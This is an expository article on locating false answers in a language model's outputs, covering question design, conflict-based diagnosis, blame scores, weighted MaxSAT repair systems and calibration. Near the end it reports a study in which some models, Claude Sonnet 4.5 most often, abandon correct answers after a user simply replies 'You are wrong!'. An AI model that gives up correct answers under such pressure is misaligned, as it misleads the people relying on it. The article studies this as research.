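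Real errors can also do less harm than random ones because of where they fall. Gui and Shen had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, judge whether pairs of citation records referred to the same paper. It was wrong on 6.6% of the 62,423 pairs that did. A program accepted some of the model's answers and inferred the others, using the rule that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. When the program took the most similar pairs first, it ended with 0.85 false conclusions for every wrong answer. When Gui and Shen instead placed the same number of errors at random among each paper's pairs, it ended with 3.48. The model had made relatively few mistakes on the pairs the program relied on, so the average error rate alone was a poor guide to the number of false conclusions.

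### Re-asking, paraphrasing and asking something else

The simplest way to get d = 3 is to ask P three times and Q three times and take the majority answer for each. This also takes six questions, and it can locate two false answers if one is about P and the other about Q. Logically different questions have no advantage over repetition in distance, but they are worth using because the model may not make the same mistake on all of them.

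Asking the same question again can help catch errors that arise by chance. A language model usually samples its words from a probability distribution, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) argues that long tasks need error correction to cope with the resulting variation. But a model that has learned the wrong opening date may give it every time. Paraphrasing the question without changing its meaning gives some protection against misleading wording, but the model still draws on the same false date.

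Logically different questions can expose a misreading that a model would repeat on a paraphrase. But the model may also make new mistakes on them, because it can know the facts and still mishandle "exactly one". Negation is a particular risk. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) checks for models that repeat their original answer to the negated question as if the "not" were missing. If P alone is true and a model does this, it answers 100111, and the six-question set correctly locates the error in "not P". The model's answer about the bridge was right, so the tester has found a weakness in how it reads questions.

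Asking a different model may yield more independent errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared groups of programs written by language models. In groups of three, all twelve models benefited more from being combined with other models than with more copies of themselves, while changing the prompt or programming language made little difference. However, the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. These results are for code, and factual questions may behave differently, but they suggest that rewording a question does little to make the answers independent.

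### Designing a set of questions

A tester can work out before the audit whether a set of questions can locate an error, by listing the permitted patterns and finding d. For two independent facts, four questions are never enough. To locate any single error among n answers, each of the four permitted patterns needs its own group of n + 1 patterns: itself and the n patterns that differ from it in one answer. With four questions that makes 20 patterns, but only 16 exist. Five questions can be enough, for example P, Q, "exactly one of P and Q is true", "not P" and "not Q".

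The shortest set may not be the best, because it uses negations. Dietterich and Bakiri recommend avoiding questions that repeat or negate each other, since the learning algorithms they used make the same mistakes on both. With two facts, P and Q, seven questions meet this condition: P, Q, both, at least one, exactly one, only P and only Q. This set has d = 4, so the tester can locate a single error and detect when there are two. Without "only Q", d is 3, which is still enough to locate one error.

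Questions that seem natural are often poor at revealing errors. In another of Dietterich and Bakiri's examples, a program identifies digits by six features, such as vertical lines and closed curves. The digits 4 and 5 differ only in whether they have a curve open to the left, so a mistake about that feature can turn a 4 into a 5 without causing a contradiction. An audit has the same weakness if only one question distinguishes two possible histories of the bridge.

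The tester should also ask the model a question even when its earlier answers imply the result. Gui and Shen give the example of three records, A, B and C, of the same paper. A model correctly matches A with B but wrongly separates B from C. A program that skips the third question will infer that A and C are different, which saves a question but produces two false conclusions that are consistent with each other. Asking about A and C might have revealed a contradiction. A tester who can see the first answers before choosing later questions can also pick ones that distinguish between the answers that could still be false.

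To test a belief the model may hold consistently, the tester needs questions the model might answer from other knowledge. For the bridge, the tester could ask which mayor opened it and when that mayor held office. The model may have learned these facts from different texts, so a wrong opening date need not affect its answers. However, the mayor's name or dates could also be wrong.

Documents can provide a more independent check because they need not share the model's false beliefs. *SERC* (2026) borrows its design from a family of error-correcting codes, replacing digits with a model's individual claims and Hamming's checks with search queries. It retrieves outside text for each group of claims and judges every claim against that text. However, the model itself summarises the text and could introduce a mistake in the summary.

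## Finding the smallest sets of answers that could be at fault

A tester who designs the questions can choose a set that makes any single error easy to locate. Often, though, the answers already exist, for example in a long text a model has written, and the tester has to work with the conflicts they contain. When conflicts overlap, comparing them can narrow down which answers could be false. Engineers developed a method for this in the 1980s to find faulty parts in electronic circuits.

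Suppose the model in the bridge example also answers yes to a fourth question, D.

- A: The bridge opened before 1900.
- B: Ada Lind was born in 1905.
- C: Ada Lind designed the bridge before it opened.
- D: The bridge opened in 1900 or later.

A and D contradict each other, so {A, D} is a conflict. {A, B, C} is still a conflict. There are no others, because B, C and D can all be true together.

Each conflict contains at least one false answer. If A is false, that explains both conflicts. If A is true, D must be false, and so must at least one of B and C. This gives three *diagnoses*: {A}, {B, D} and {C, D}. A diagnosis is a set of answers whose falsity would explain every conflict, and it is smallest in the sense that it has no unnecessary member. {B, D} is a diagnosis even though it has more members than {A}, because neither B nor D explains both conflicts alone, but {A, B} is not, because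 A is enough.

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, proved that this reasoning works for any system whose normal behaviour a suitable logic can describe. In Reiter's theory, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. The diagnoses are the *minimal hitting sets* of the conflicts, which are the sets that include at least one member of every conflict and would miss a conflict if any member were removed. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, reached the same result independently. One of Reiter's examples is an adding circuit with five logic gates. As with the bridge, the circuit has two conflicts, one with two members and one with three, and they share one member.

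### A correct output can narrow the suspects

De Kleer and Williams illustrate the method with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Adder 1 adds the products of multipliers 1 and 2, and adder 2 adds the products of multipliers 2 and 3. With the inputs in the example, every product should be 6 and both sums should be 12. An engineer measures 10 at adder 1 and 12 at adder 2.

The wrong sum shows that multiplier 1, multiplier 2 and adder 1 cannot all be working. The correct sum also produces a conflict. If multiplier 1 and adder 1 work, multiplier 2 must have produced 4 for the first sum to be 10. If multiplier 3 and adder 2 also work, the second sum should then be 10, but it is 12. So multipliers 1 and 3 and the two adders cannot all be working.

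There are four diagnoses: multiplier 1 alone, adder 1 alone, multipliers 2 and 3 together, or multiplier 2 and adder 2 together. Multiplier 2 cannot be the only faulty part, because its mistake would have affected both sums.

If only one part is faulty, it must belong to every conflict. For the circuit, this leaves two candidates, multiplier 1 and adder 1, so assuming a single fault does not always identify the faulty part. For the bridge, it leaves only answer A. If there could be more than one fault, A could be true and two other answers false.

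### Finding conflicts and diagnoses

The simplest way to find every conflict is to check small sets before large ones and skip any set that contains a conflict already found. For the bridge, the tester checks the four single answers, then the six pairs, and finds {A, D}. Two of the four triples contain A and D, so only {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} need checking, which brings the total to 12 checks.

Reiter's procedure usually needs fewer conflicts, because it searches for a new one only when those already found don't account for every inconsistency. It requires a checker that returns a conflict whenever a set of answers is inconsistent.

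1. The tester checks all four answers, and the checker returns {A, D}. Either A or D must be false, so the tester tries each in turn.
2. The tester sets A aside and checks B, C and D. They are consistent, so {A} is a diagnosis.
3. The tester sets D aside and checks A, B and C. The checker returns {A, B, C}, so one of these must be false as well as D.
4. The tester skips the combination of D and A, because A is a diagnosis by itself.
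5. The tester sets D and B aside and checks A and C. They are consistent, so {B, D} is a diagnosis.
6. The tester sets D and C aside and checks A and B. They are consistent, so {C, D} is a diagnosis.

The procedure takes five checks here, the same number as for Reiter's adding circuit. It finds diagnoses with one member first, then those with two, and so on, so a tester who thinks three or more errors are very unlikely can stop after the pairs.

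The work of checking every set of answers can rise steeply with the number of answers. Four answers have 15 non-empty subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. Checking only pairs and triples takes less work, but 200 answers still have 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. De Kleer and Williams save work by considering only the parts of a circuit that interact, which helps because designers usually limit the connections between parts. Similarly, a tester can avoid comparing an answer about a bridge with one about polar bears.

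The list of diagnoses can also become too long to use. In the earlier example of 200 answers with 40 contradictory pairs, no two pairs share an answer, so a diagnosis consists of one answer from each pair. That gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible diagnoses. Each contains 40 answers, so preferring the diagnosis with the fewest errors does not narrow the list.

### Testing the preference for the fewest errors

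Reiter favours a single fault because parts normally fail independently. De Kleer and Williams also assume independence, and calculate the initial probability of an explanation by multiplying the failure probabilities of the parts it blames by the probabilities that all the other parts work. Suppose each answer about the bridge has a probability p of being false before the tester considers the contradictions. The probability that only A is false is then proportional to p(1 − p)³, and the probability that only B and D are false is proportional to p²(1 − p)². The first probability is (1 − p)/p times the second, which is 19 times if p is 5% and four times if p is 20%.

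Other explanations are also possible. For example, A and B could both be false, even though A being false would be enough to explain the conflicts. If the bridge opened on a single date, exactly one of A and D is true, and seven combinations of true and false answers are possible. Adding up their probabilities gives a probability of 1/(2 − (1 − p)²) that A is false. This is 91% if p is 5% and 74% if p is 20%.

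The probability that A is the *only* false answer is lower, at 82% and 47% respectively. So if the model gets one answer in five wrong, the tester would be right to suspect A but should not assume B, C and D are all true.

The larger problem is that errors may not be independent. If the model confuses Ada Lind with a designer born a generation later, it may date both her birth and the bridge too late, making B and D false together. If such a confusion occurs about 4% of the time, and errors otherwise arise independently at a rate of 5%, it is as likely that only B and D are false as that only A is. Counting false answers treats this single confusion as two errors. De Kleer and Williams note that their method could be extended to faults that depend on each other, but that this would require a great deal of data.

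A single-fault assumption can also rule out a part that is certainly faulty. Reiter returns to the circuit with the sums of 10 and 12 and supposes that an engineer measures the product of multiplier 2 and gets 5, which none of the four original diagnoses allows. Multiplier 2 should have produced 6, so it must be faulty, and each of the four new diagnoses includes it and two other parts. An engineer who had assumed a single fault would have suspected only multiplier 1 and adder 1.

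### Answers outside every conflict

A diagnosis leaves out any answer that the conflicts give no reason to blame, but that answer may still be false. For example, an answer about the colour of the railings belongs to no conflict. If errors are independent and it had a 5% chance of being false before the diagnosis, it still does afterwards.

De Kleer and Williams make the same point about circuits. An inverter is a gate that should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If its output is stuck at 1, it still gives the right result whenever the input is 0. So De Kleer and Williams do not conclude that the parts involved are working when two calculations of the same value agree.

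New evidence can remove the special reason to suspect an answer that belongs to a conflict. If a document shows that A is false, that explains both conflicts, and the error probabilities of B and C fall back to what they were before the contradictions, but not to zero.

### Dividing the blame

A tester can score each answer for its part in the conflicts instead of listing diagnoses. Hunter and Konieczny, in *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, divide the blame for each conflict equally, so each answer in a conflict of k answers receives 1/k. An answer in several conflicts receives the sum of its shares. With the conflicts {A, D} and {A, B, C}, A scores 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, D scores 1/2, and B and C score 1/3 each.

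Hunter and Konieczny showed that this score is a form of the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each contributes. To calculate it for the bridge, the tester adds the four answers one at a time and gives each answer a point for every conflict it completes. In the order B, D, A, C, A completes {A, D} and C completes {A, B, C}, so each gets one point. Averaging the points over all 24 orders gives the same scores as before, because each member of a conflict is equally likely to be the last one added and so receives an equal share of the point.

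The scores add up to 2, the number of conflicts, and are not error probabilities. The table compares them with the error probabilities calculated by assuming that errors are independent.

| Answer | Conflicts | Shapley value | Error probability if p = 5% | Error probability if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5/6 | 91.1% | 73.5% |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | 9.1% | 29.4% |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | 9.1% | 29.4% |
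| D | 1 | 1/2 | 8.9% | 26.5% |

Both methods rank A first but order the rest differently. D has a higher Shapley value than B or C because it shares its conflict with only one other answer, but it is slightly less likely to be false. If D is false, A is true, so B or C must also be false, making at least two errors. B can be false whether or not A is. The Shapley value is therefore not a reliable way for a tester to decide which answers to check first, if the aim is to start with those most likely to be false.

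The scores also depend on how inconsistency is measured. *On the Measure of Conflicts* (Hunter and Konieczny, 2010) treats Shapley values as a family based on different measures. Suppose the tester gives a point only to the answer that first makes the set contradictory, instead of counting every conflict. A's share is then 7/12, D's is 1/4, and B and C have 1/12 each. These shares don't measure how often the model makes mistakes, even though they add up to 1 like probabilities.

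Such information has to come from outside the conflict. *Belief revision by examples* (Liberatore, 2018) describes a vehicle with two long-range sensors, where one identifies an object as a wall and the other identifies it as a fence. When the vehicle gets closer, its cameras show a fence, which is a reason to favour the second sensor the next time their readings conflict. A tester can likewise use a model's past errors to decide how much confidence to place in each of its answers.

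### A network trained to find the odd one out

The methods so far work only if the tester can state exactly which answers conflict. Song, Son and Lee (2025) instead trained a small language model, SC-Energy, to judge whether a set of statements is consistent (*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*). It reads the whole set at once, because comparing statements in pairs would miss a conflict such as {A, B, C}.

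SC-Energy gives each set a number, called its energy, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. During training, it compares a consistent set S_C with an inconsistent set S_I, and incurs a penalty of

max(0, E(S_C) − E(S_I) + α),

where E is the energy and α is a small margin, set at 0.01. The penalty is zero only if the inconsistent set has an energy at least α higher. The researchers also merged sets to teach the network degrees of inconsistency. Two inconsistent sets together should have a higher energy than one, while adding a consistent set to an inconsistent one should lower the energy. They then chose a threshold above which SC-Energy classifies a set as inconsistent.

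To find a statement that may be false, a program leaves out each statement in turn and calculates the energy of the rest. It reports the statement whose absence gives the lowest energy, removes it, and repeats the process until SC-Energy classifies the remaining statements as consistent or only two are left. Each round takes about one calculation per statement, so this needs much less computation than searching every subset. But the program removes one statement at a time and never puts one back, so it returns one explanation instead of a list of diagnoses.

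Song and colleagues tested this on question-and-answer pairs that another team had generated from descriptions of images. They made each inconsistent set by changing one answer in a consistent set. For sets with at least four pairs, they confirmed by hand that only one pair's removal would restore consistency. They also merged up to four sets, so a test could contain zero to four altered answers. The method scored an exact match only if it found all the altered answers and reported no others.

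| Method | Exact matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-Energy | 92.3% | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| Classifier with two outputs | 78.4% | 88.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 84.6% | 98.5% |

Recall is the share of altered answers that a method flagged, and precision is the share of flagged answers that had been altered. GPT-4o missed very few altered answers, but it flagged unaltered ones more often than SC-Energy did. SC-Energy had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on thousands of sets, while GPT-4o had only five worked examples in its instructions.

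SC-Energy's performance also depends heavily on its training data. When Song and colleagues trained it only on a second dataset, of subtler contradictions between sentences, it scored 0.508 out of 1 at detecting inconsistency in the image questions, while GPT-4o scored 0.926. Training on both datasets raised SC-Energy's score to 0.969, so a tester would probably need training examples from the subject under audit.

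### An altered answer is not necessarily a false one

A method scores well on the test by finding the answer that the researchers changed, which is not the same as finding a false answer. One of their examples has three answers about a desk: its colour is brown, it is brown, and it is pink. If the desk has only one colour, "pink" conflicts with each of the other two answers, so the diagnoses are "pink" alone or both "brown" answers. The researchers had changed the answer about pink from no to yes, so a method is marked correct if it reports "pink".

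But if the desk is pink, the altered answer is true and the other two are false. The researchers removed the images from the data, so SC-Energy cannot tell these cases apart and would report the same answer in both. A single false answer is also not always the best explanation, because a model that mistook the desk's colour once would probably get both answers about brown wrong.

A high score on this test therefore shows that a method can find the smallest change that restores consistency. That change identifies the false answer only if all the other answers are true. The researchers started with consistent sets and changed one answer in each, but a model under audit may have made several related mistakes.

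### Letting a model check its own answers

In another experiment, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o groups of related questions about physical processes, such as how more or less water on the ground affects rainfall. The model answered each question separately, choosing "more" or "less". The researchers used rules to check the answers for consistency and found that 48.9% of the groups were inconsistent. They then gave GPT-4o its own answers and asked it whether those answers were consistent.

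GPT-4o detected only 39.2% of its inconsistent groups and correctly accepted 79.6% of the consistent ones. Its overall accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 51.1% for calling every group consistent. SC-Energy detected 54.8% of the inconsistent groups and was 68.7% accurate overall. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may perform better. Some of the questions were awkwardly worded, such as one asking how less water would affect "less rain". A group in which GPT-4o got every answer wrong also counted as consistent.

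Mistakes in the consistency check also affect the diagnosis. If the checker misses {A, B, C} in the bridge example, the only known conflict is {A, D}, and D looks like a possible single error even though it would not explain the missed conflict. De Kleer and Williams point out that missing a conflict leaves too many explanations but never excludes the correct one. A false alarm can exclude the correct explanation. If the checker wrongly reports that B and D conflict, {A} is no longer a diagnosis, and the tester would conclude that at least two answers are false even if only A is.

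## Using confidence to choose among the suspects

A tester who prefers the diagnosis with the fewest errors treats every answer as equally reliable, but a model is usually surer of some answers than others. The tester can use these differences to choose among the diagnoses. Suppose this table shows the model's confidence in each of its four answers about the bridge. Each confidence is the probability that the answer is correct, before the tester considers the contradictions.

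| Answer | Confidence | Odds of being correct | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bridge opened before 1900 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| B: Ada Lind was born in 1905 | 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| C: Ada Lind designed the bridge before it opened | 0.7 | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |
| D: The bridge opened in 1900 or later | 0.6 | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |

A and D are opposites, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.5. The tester can treat A and D as conflicting reports from two sources, one right nine times in ten and the other six times in ten.

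### The cheapest repair

The last column is the natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*. A tester can use it to look for the set of answers with the lowest total log-odds whose reversal would remove the remaining contradictions. Computer scientists call this kind of problem weighted maximum satisfiability, or *weighted MaxSAT*. In the version that *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes, a solution must satisfy every hard clause but may violate soft clauses, each of which has a weight. A program called a solver searches for the solution whose violated clauses have the lowest total weight.

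In the bridge example, the hard clauses are that exactly one of A and D is true and that A, B and C are not all true. The soft clauses are the model's four answers, each weighted by the penalty for reversing it. The penalty is 2.20 for reversing A, 1.79 for reversing B and D, and 1.25 for reversing C and D. The repair with the lowest penalty therefore reverses C and D, although reversing A alone would also restore consistency. Under this repair, the bridge opened before 1900 and Lind, who was born in 1905, did not design it.

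Log-odds are the right costs if errors are independent. Let pᵢ be the confidence of answer i. The probability that the answers in a set S are false and all the others are true is

P(S) = P₀ × ∏ (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, multiplying over the answers in S,

where P₀ is the product of all the confidences. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln P(S) = −ln P₀ + ∑ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), adding over the answers in S.

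The term −ln P₀ is the same for every set, so the set with the lowest total cost is the most probable. The contradictions exclude some sets but do not change how the others rank. The total cost of {C, D} is 0.94 lower than that of {A}, so {C, D} is about 2.6 times as probable.

Using different penalties can change which answers the solver reverses. If the tester used the confidences themselves as penalties, the penalty would be 0.9 for reversing A, 1.3 for reversing C and D, and 1.4 for reversing B and D, so the solver would reverse A. Confidences understate the difference between a fairly reliable answer and a very reliable one. A confidence of 0.9 is only one and a half times a confidence of 0.6, but the corresponding odds of 9 to 1 are six times odds of 3 to 2.

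### How likely the cheapest repair is to be right

The most probable set of false answers may still have a low probability. Seven sets are compatible with the constraints, and dividing the probability of each by the total for all seven gives the following figures.

| False answers | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C, D | 1.25 | 39.6% |
| B, D | 1.79 | 23.1% |
| A | 2.20 | 15.4% |
| B, C, D | 2.64 | 9.9% |
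| A, C | 3.04 | 6.6% |
| A, B | 3.58 | 3.8% |
| A, B, C | 4.43 | 1.6% |

The repair chosen by the solver has only a 40% chance of being exactly right. The tester can find the probability that a single answer is wrong by adding up the probabilities of the rows in which it appears. This gives 27% for A, 38% for B, 58% for C and 73% for D. D is therefore the best answer to check first, but B can't be ruled out just because the solver didn't change it.

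The repair still helps on average. The four error probabilities add up to 1.96, so the tester should expect about two false answers. Reversing C and D lowers the expected number to 1.36.

The minimum-weight repair can reverse an answer that is probably true. If the confidence of C were 0.79 instead of 0.7, {C, D} would still be the minimum-weight repair, but the error probability of C would be only 46%. A tester who reversed just the answers with an error probability above 50% would reverse only D, leaving A, B and C in contradiction. As with Foley's cups, the contradiction is acceptable if the answers are used one at a time, but not if they are combined in an argument.

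With hundreds of answers, there are too many possible sets of errors to list, but programs can approximate the sums. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting long texts written by language models, uses such an approximation and reports that each calculation took less than 0.05 seconds.

### Three systems from 2021 to 2023

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, applied weighted MaxSAT to Macaw, a question-answering model. They asked it yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and collected 2,612 constraints, mainly from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. Most constraints were implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The rest ruled out belonging to two neighbouring categories, such as dog and bird. The penalty for reversing an answer was Macaw's confidence in it, scaled to balance it against the penalty for breaking a constraint.

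Macaw answered, for example, that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Reversing "plant" would have caused further contradictions, because Macaw had also answered that a pine is a tree. The solver therefore reversed the false answer, "vertebrate".

Macaw's errors suited this method. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Constraints that forbid something from belonging to two categories at once are good at exposing such mistakes. The answer key also favoured the method, because the researchers labelled some statements by hand and derived the rest using the same constraints. An answer that broke a constraint was therefore likely to be marked wrong.

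Collecting constraints by hand is slow. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system that replaces this step with a second model trained to detect whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The penalty for breaking a relation is higher when the second model is more confident in it, and the answers are weighted by log-odds. In one illustration, Tbilisi is the most likely answer to both "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" The second model detects the contradiction, and the solver changes the first answer to Kabul, the next candidate.

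The most consistent answers are not always the most accurate. When Mitchell and colleagues ran ConCoRD with the hand-collected constraints instead of the estimated ones, consistency rose from 92.0% to 93.4%, but the accuracy score fell from 91.4 to 86.2. They suggest that filtering out doubtful relations worked better than rigidly following the hand-collected constraints.

On questions about pictures, ConCoRD chose between the two most likely answers from a model called LXMERT, raising LXMERT's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6%. A perfect choice between the two would have given 82.4%, so using contradictions and confidence together achieved less than a third of the possible gain.

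In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model supply the rules as well. Their system, REFLEX, prompts a model called Entailer for reasons why each possible answer to a multiple-choice question might be true, then for reasons for those reasons, up to five levels deep. It also has Entailer judge whether each statement is true and each rule holds. On one question, Entailer judged it false that heating ice leaves a puddle, but true that heating ice melts it and that melting produces a puddle. The repair with the lowest total penalty was to reverse the first judgement, which gave the correct answer.

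REFLEX can also identify a rule as the error, which covers the suspects that a plain diagnosis leaves out. Each rule has a penalty for being broken. If that penalty is smaller than the penalty for reversing any of the answers involved, the solver keeps the answers and REFLEX discards the rule. This also makes perfect consistency easier to reach, because a system can drop any rule its answers violate.

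The table shows each system's results before and after the repair. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey. The accuracy scores for the first two systems are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the model accepts. REFLEX's accuracy scores are percentages of correct answers.

| System | Test | Consistency | Accuracy score |
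|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Animals and plants | 72.5% → 96.0% | 69.3 → 85.8 |
| ConCoRD | Animals and plants | 83.5% → 92.0% | 83.1 → 91.4 |
| REFLEX | EntailmentBank (science) | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| REFLEX | OBQA (science) | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| REFLEX | QuaRTz (cause and effect) | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2 → 80.0 |

The first two rows do not show which system is better, because they start from different scores even though both teams used the large version of Macaw and nearly the same data. The contrast with REFLEX is more informative, because its repairs made the answers much more consistent but hardly more accurate. This is likely because REFLEX took its rules from the model whose answers it was repairing. BeliefBank's constraints came from people and ConCoRD's from a second model, so both added information that Macaw's answers did not contain.

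### Successors and current models

Most later systems drop one part of this design. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) drops the solver and instead trains a model to satisfy the constraints, which does better than ConCoRD on the BeliefBank questions. Other systems keep a separate repair step but do not use the model's confidence in its answers.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Its method, QXR, asks a model whether a set of claims is consistent, narrows an inconsistent set down to a conflict, and deletes a few claims, including at least one from every conflict it has found. The paper compared QXR with asking the model directly for the largest consistent subset. On sets of about 28 claims, each containing two to six contradictory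 pairs, Opus 4.6 alone kept 57.4% of the claims it should have kept, and QXR raised this to 96.8%. On a second dataset, Opus 4.6 did slightly better alone, with an F1 score of 0.989 against 0.964 with QXR.

These scores do not measure whether QXR finds the false claim. Every deletion carries the same penalty, and the scoring accepts any smallest repair, so deleting either member of a contradictory pair counts as correct. He and colleagues suggest a lower penalty for deleting less reliable claims, but leave this as an extension.

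Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, had models compare dates and places in pairs, then reversed comparisons until they all fit a single order. For 20 dates from the arts, they had to reverse about 4% of the comparisons by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 15% of those by o4-mini. They report that this method can recover the true order when there are few errors. A map of the American states rebuilt from GPT-4o's answers resembled the real one, while the map from Qwen2-7B, a much smaller and less consistent model, looked close to random.

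Some systems choose which answer to change by its place in the conversation. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a repair that first tries to change or weaken the newest answer and retracts earlier ones only if that fails. If a tester asked the bridge questions in the order A, B, C, D, this rule would change C and then D, but in the order D, C, B, A, it would change only A. The order of the questions gives no information about the bridge, so it is a poor substitute for confidence.

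*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's text into claims, retrieves passages about them, and calculates the probability that each claim is true. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5 of being true and each passage with 0.99. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9, so the claim's probability falls to 0.32. When a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59. The method locates errors by checking claims against retrieved passages and does not use contradictions among the claims themselves.

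Researchers have used confidence to resolve the simplest kind of conflict, in which a model gives different answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) samples several answers and takes a vote weighted by the model's confidence in each. An adjustable setting determines how much confidence counts, and at one extreme the method becomes an ordinary majority vote. But neither the repairs by He, Lin, Marinescu and their colleagues nor the one that starts with the newest answer uses the model's own confidence to choose between answers to different questions. The main evidence for using confidence this way still comes from models of 2021 to 2023.

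### When the repair makes things worse

Weighted MaxSAT fails when the model is most confident in a false answer. Suppose the bridge opened in 1935 and Lind designed it. Only A is then false, but the model gave it a confidence of 0.9. The solver keeps A and reverses the true answers C and D, so the number of false answers rises from one to three. This can happen even when the confidences are accurate. With the figures in the bridge example, A is the only false answer 15% of the time.

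REFLEX made this kind of mistake on a question about which body of water could always provide fresh water. Entailer correctly rejected river deltas. But it was very confident that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the correct answer. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 30% of the failures to false beliefs that the solver left uncorrected. In about another 30%, REFLEX had not generated a rule it needed.

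Errors with a common cause also mislead the solver, because it adds up penalties as if each answer were separate evidence. Suppose the tester asks D in four different wordings and the model answers yes each time with a confidence of 0.6. Reversing all four answers carries a penalty of 1.62, and reversing C as well brings the total to 2.47. Reversing A carries a penalty of only 2.20, so the solver now picks A as the false answer. If the model relied on the same date every time, the extra wordings gave the tester no new evidence, but they still changed the solver's choice. A false belief that the model repeats often enough can therefore outweigh a true answer in which it is more confident.

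Methods that use related facts require a similar assumption. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) judges an answer by how well the model answers questions about neighbouring facts. Its derivation assumes that the model's answers to these neighbouring questions are independent of each other if the model has a well-organised grasp of the subject and answers the main question correctly.

Wrong or unreliable rules can add up too. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but BeliefBank's solver reversed this. Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linking these features to cats together outweighed a strong rule supporting the original answer. The opposite risk arises when a statement has many consequences, because a few mistaken answers about them can be enough to overturn it. ConCoRD reduces this risk by giving extra credit when a statement and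 its consequence are both accepted.

Giving each rule a confidence lets the solver reject rules as well as answers. In the bridge example, suppose the tester doubts the rule that A, B and C contradict each other, perhaps because two women might be named Ada Lind. D must still be false if A is true, so the solver has to choose between reversing C and breaking the rule. If the penalty for breaking the rule is also its log-odds, it is smaller than the penalty for reversing C whenever the tester's confidence in the rule is below 0.7, the model's confidence in C. The solver would then reverse D alone. If the rule is correct, the repaired answers still contain an error.

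### What calibration contributes

A model is *calibrated* if its confidences match its record, so that, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The solver's choice of repair depends on calibration. If answers like A are correct less than about 78% of the time, instead of 90%, then {A} becomes the most probable set of errors and the solver has chosen the wrong set.

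Miscalibration does not always change which repair is most probable. If every log-odds figure is twice as large as it should be, halving them all leaves the repairs in the same order, with {C, D} still first. But the chance that {C, D} is exactly right falls from 40% to 26%, and the error probability of A rises from 27% to 41%. If a model is evenly overconfident, the tester can therefore choose the same repair but trust it too much. Uneven overconfidence is worse, because it can change which answers the solver reverses.

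The early systems all needed correction on this point. Entailer's raw scores clustered near 0 and 1, so REFLEX rescales a score c to e^(9(c − 1)), which turns 0.9 into 0.41 and 0.6 into 0.03. Kassner and colleagues chose the 9 and several other settings using questions with known answers. BeliefBank and ConCoRD also used labelled examples to balance the answers against the rules. All three systems therefore relied on known answers to tune how they resolve contradictions, although finding a contradiction requires none.

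For recent models, the closest evidence is about how stable their answers are, which is different from calibration. *Certainty robustness* (2026) counted how many of the models' answers were correct before and after the reply "You are wrong!"

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 166 | 14 (8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 114 | 30 (23%) |
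| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 49 | 93 (71%) |

If testers treat an answer as doubtful whenever the model gives it up when challenged, they will doubt most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers. Giving up an answer means something different for Gemini 3 Pro, so testers need to check a measure of confidence on each model before relying on it.

Disagreement between repeated runs is another possible measure of doubt. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) used it to predict which of 100 questions GPT-4o would get wrong. The measure ranked a randomly chosen failure as more doubtful than a randomly chosen success about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A signal this weak can break a tie between two suspects but gives little reason to overrule a confident answer.

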